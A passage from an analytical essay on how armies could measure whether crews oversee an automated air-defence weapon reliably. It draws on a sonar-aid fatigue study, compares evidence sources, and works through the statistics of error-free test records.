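Smith and colleagues' study comes closest to a military programme that measures these things. They asked active-duty personnel with formal training in the task to search sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. The images came from practice missions, and the researchers had inserted synthetic targets, so they knew every right answer. An aid circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. Everyone did one session without the aid and three with it, over about 24 hours without sleep. The researchers analysed data from 36 of the 41 participants, because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake.

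| With the aid | Rested (morning or evening) | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Average time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence in false detections (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Tiredness made no clear difference to misuse or disuse. But by the next morning, participants were more confident in their false detections and trusted the aid less. In the real job, such confidence ratings help the navy decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a study that recorded only "accept" and "reject" would have missed this danger. One weakness of the study is that all participants were most tired in the last sessions, when they had also had the most practice, and practice may have offset some of the harm from fatigue.

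The aid did not help people find targets either. Rested participants found 79% of them both with and without it. Accepting a quarter of the wrong cues therefore does not prove that the aid made anyone worse overall, but it does suggest that the battery's limits would be hard to meet. If its crews made errors at the rested rates, the battery would fire at about five of the 20 friendly or civilian aircraft, and crews would veto attacks on more than 200 of the 980 real threats. People who scan sonar images for an hour may behave quite differently from people who have ten seconds to stop a missile, so these figures are not a forecast.

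### Where the evidence could come from

No single source of evidence can support the whole case. The table compares five of them.

| Source | Realism | Ground truth | Secrecy | Consent | Effect of being watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Real screens and workload, no danger | Exact | Moderate | Volunteers can withdraw | Strong |
| Field exercise with planted errors | Real crews, weapon and weather, no real enemy | Exact for the planted errors | High, because outsiders may observe | General consent, without warning of each error | Weaker over a long exercise |
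| Replay of a recorded engagement | Real data, but no danger | Good if someone later identified the object | High | New crews can volunteer | Strong |
| Logs from operations | Complete | Often missing | Very high | Operators can hardly refuse | Weak once routine, unless commanders punish |
| Inquiry after a strike | Complete, for one event | Sometimes good | Often very high | Witnesses may have no choice | Affects testimony more than the decision |

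Simulators are the cheapest way to reproduce a rare mistake repeatedly, and they let researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the length of a shift. Smith's participants worked in a soundproof booth while researchers checked by webcam that they stayed awake. People who know they are being watched may search harder than they would on an ordinary night. Participants received $525 for finishing. They needed their officer's approval but could withdraw without penalty. These protections are sensible, but volunteers may differ from soldiers who would not have signed up.

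Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from a published trial. Smith and colleagues withheld the aid's hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so readers can see how often participants accepted its cues but cannot tell how often they should have. An allied officer or a member of parliament would face the same problem with the battery. One solution is to let reviewers with security clearance see the secret figures and publish whether the crews met limits set beforehand.

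In a field exercise, testers could give the battery false labels for friendly aircraft while its launchers held no live missiles. Crews could agree at the start of a month to some planted errors without being told when they would occur. It is hard to choose how many errors to plant. If half the labels are wrong, crews will soon doubt all of them and be more suspicious than they would be in service. If only 2% are wrong, as in the example, an exercise with 200 labels contains four mistakes. A long exercise spread over many crews costs more but avoids teaching them to expect an error every few minutes.

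Replays, which put new crews through a recorded engagement, can show how many other competent crews would have fired at an aircraft like the one the *Vincennes* shot down. They can also test whether a new display would have helped. But the recorded events don't change in response to a new crew's actions, so if the crew radios an aircraft that the original crew never called, nobody knows what its pilot would have answered.

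A replay also depends on a good record. Jayanti and Avin recommend that designers consider what information goes to the operator, to distant command centres and into logs for later investigation. For the battery, a useful log would include the software version, everything on the operator's display, the evidence the operator opened, the time of each action, the number of other targets waiting and, if known, what the object turned out to be.

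The main difficulty with logs from real operations is finding out whether the operator's decision was correct. An approved attack may leave wreckage to examine, but after a veto the object may fly away. In *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon*, Maathuis and Cools describe a proposal to mine flight engagement records for patterns of safe behaviour. If those records count an attack as correct merely because nobody reported a mistake, software trained on them could learn to repeat undiscovered errors.

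An army could reduce this problem by investigating a random sample of both approvals and vetoes, using evidence that arrived later. The sample has to be random because complaints and press reports lead investigators mainly to visible disasters. Analysts should report cases they can't resolve as unknown and calculate the error rate twice, counting all the unknown cases first as correct and then as wrong. If 10 of 300 sampled approvals were mistaken and 60 remain unknown, the true share of mistaken approvals in the sample is between about 3% and 23%. A range that wide would at least give the army a reason to spend money on resolving the unknown cases.

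Operational data can sometimes show both whether a measure protects civilians and whether it hinders the mission. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, described forces that began to plan around the risk of civilian casualties, partly by using surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. The available data suggested that civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions. This is encouraging evidence that protecting civilians need not endanger soldiers, but it concerns the planning of whole operations. An extra hour of surveillance before a raid is far less dangerous to soldiers than an extra ten seconds of delay when a missile is approaching.

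Logging operators' decisions may also change those decisions. If a commander ranks crews by their vetoes, operators will learn to veto as often as the commander prefers. An army can limit this by keeping research data out of performance reviews. But it cannot promise complete confidentiality, because the same log might be evidence of a war crime, and victims have a claim to it. A workable rule might protect honest errors from career penalties while leaving serious violations open to investigators. Some operators would still withhold information in interviews, which is another reason to record their actions as they happen.

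Inquiries find facts that logs don't contain. Investigators can ask survivors who was in a building, or discover that an operator's headset had failed. Inquiries are useful for learning how an error happened and for improving the next exercise, which might deliberately include the same kind of error.

### How many decisions are enough

Suppose crews make *n* decisions in an exercise without a mistake. Their true error rate may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

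(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n

A record of 300 decisions without an error shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 decisions without an error. One error raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even crews that meet the standard will often fail the 3,000-decision test. If their true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, they will still make at least one error almost two times out of three.

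The amount of testing needed also depends on what counts as a decision. To show that crews miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong labels, the army would need to test them on 3,000 wrong labels. If only 2% of labels are wrong, that means 150,000 labels in all, or 5,000 hours of exercises at one label every two minutes.

The claim is easier to show in parts. The battery's limit is one wrongful attack per 1,000 hostile labels. The army could show that the battery meets this limit by showing that no more than 2% of hostile labels are wrong and that crews miss no more than 5% of the wrong ones, because 5% of 2% is 1 in 1,000. Showing that crews miss no more than 5% of wrong labels takes about 60 wrong labels if crews catch every one, or about 150 if they miss three. Showing that crews veto fewer than 1% of sound attacks takes about 300 sound attacks without a mistaken veto.

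This saving depends on planting errors like those that occur in service. Suppose testers plant only slow airliners on regular routes, and crews catch them all. In service, half of the wrong labels turn out to be fast jets with failed transponders, and crews miss 40% of those. Crews will then miss about 20% of all wrong labels, and the battery will fire at four friendly or civilian aircraft per 1,000 labels instead of the one calculated from the exercise.

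#### Why 972 decisions are not 972 pieces of evidence

In the Australian experiment, 81 trainees made 12 decisions each, or 972 in total. If they had made no errors, the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on their error rate. But the formula assumes that each decision is independent, and a trainee who misunderstands the briefing may get several clips wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where each trainee gets either everything right or everything wrong, the experiment contains only 81 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 3.7%.

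Most real cases fall between these extremes. If *N* is the number of decisions, *m* the number per person, and *r* the correlation between decisions by the same person, the equivalent number of independent decisions is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The naval trial allows a rough estimate of *r*. At the rested session, participants' disuse rates varied with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced about 18 points if each person had judged five correct cues, the most a session could contain. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.2. At that value, 972 decisions provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones, and the upper limit for a clean record is about 1%.

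Test results are even weaker evidence when crews share test material or training. The Australian trainees all saw the same oddly shaped camera, which could have misled all of them. Crews taught by the same instructor may share a bad habit. To learn about crews in general, an army should test many crews a few times each instead of a few crews many times. If 60 crews drawn at random all pass, fewer than about 5% of crews are likely to be of the kind that fails. A thousand good decisions from each of three crews would be much weaker evidence about other crews.

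### When old evidence stops counting

Suppose an army has collected 3,000 decisions without an error, 1,000 with each of three versions of the battery's software. If the versions behave differently, only the decisions made with the latest version count directly, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The earlier decisions may still be useful if engineers can show that the updates didn't change the labels or the display. Under ASEMS, the contractor should demonstrate that data from previous use apply to the updated system.

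Accuracy can also decline without an update. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that drift and decay make a system less accurate over time, however rigorous the tests before deployment. A crew whose trust in the battery matched its accuracy in spring may therefore trust it too much by autumn, though nothing on the screen has changed. Regular tests with objects of known identity could detect this. Puscas adds that operators of a system that continues to learn in service need further training to keep their expectations in line with it.

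A new enemy can make the statistics unreliable, because the formula assumes that future cases resemble a random draw from those in the test. An enemy who learns that crews hesitate over aircraft on civilian routes will send drones along those routes. The crews' disuse rate could then jump from 1% to 30% in a week, even though they and their equipment are as good as before. Testers should therefore employ people to play the enemy and look for cases that crews get wrong. The error rate in these tests will be higher than in ordinary service, but the tests will show what a competent attacker could exploit.

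Old evidence is weaker for a new crew because nobody has tested that crew. The army can extend its results to new crews if they have had the same training as the tested crews and pass the same exercise. If it shortens the training because a war has begun, it needs new results for crews trained that way.

### If combat cannot be studied well enough

These methods may not reach the situations that matter most. No ethics committee would let researchers frighten soldiers as badly as a real attack does, and an army cannot assign units at random to fight with a faulty weapon. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations, because parts of the system interact unpredictably and war produces unexpected situations. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* similarly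 argues that testers cannot fully anticipate or measure emergent behaviour.

The objection defeats a claim that operators will control a weapon well in any battle, but it is less damaging to a claim about one weapon in one kind of place. An army can restrict use to the conditions it has tested, and Deveraux makes restriction one of the four pillars of his framework. Puscas lists practical ways to do this, including limits on target types and on where and when the weapon operates. For the battery, the army might allow automatic fire only when the tested software is running, the surrounding airspace is closed to airliners, and the crew has been on duty for less than eight hours.

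Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces are unusually well placed to shape how people use machines, because they control testing, training and doctrine. To support her point that more human control is not always safer, she notes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. But catapult launches are all much alike, and no enemy chooses their conditions, so the Navy could learn when pilots should leave control to the computer far more easily than it could learn when a crew should let a battery fire.

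Restrictions work best where the army can control the surroundings, such as a stretch of sea that airliners and fishing boats have left. They work badly in towns, where the mix of soldiers and civilians can change within hours and the operators may not notice. Spayne and colleagues expect that some autonomous systems will never meet the standard for certification. If nobody can test a weapon where commanders want to use it, refusing to field it may be the only restriction that protects the people there.

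Limits can also endanger the people the weapon defends. ASEMS tells officials who approve a system with restrictions to ask how they will inform users, how they will enforce the limits, and whether the limits create new hazards. Suppose a swarm of an unfamiliar type of drone approaches the base at night, when the crew has been on duty for ten hours. The commander can keep to the tested conditions, but then the crew must approve each shot and some drones may get through. If the commander switches to automatic fire instead, the battery may hit a friendly jet, and nobody has measured how likely that is.

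The army should decide before that night who may break the limit and what they must do first, such as ordering friendly aircraft out of the area. A commander who breaks it to save the base may be making the right choice, but cannot cite the assurance case to justify it. The crew's log should mark the engagement as outside the tested conditions so that analysts do not add it to the earlier results. Testers can recreate the attack in a simulator and run it with other tired crews.
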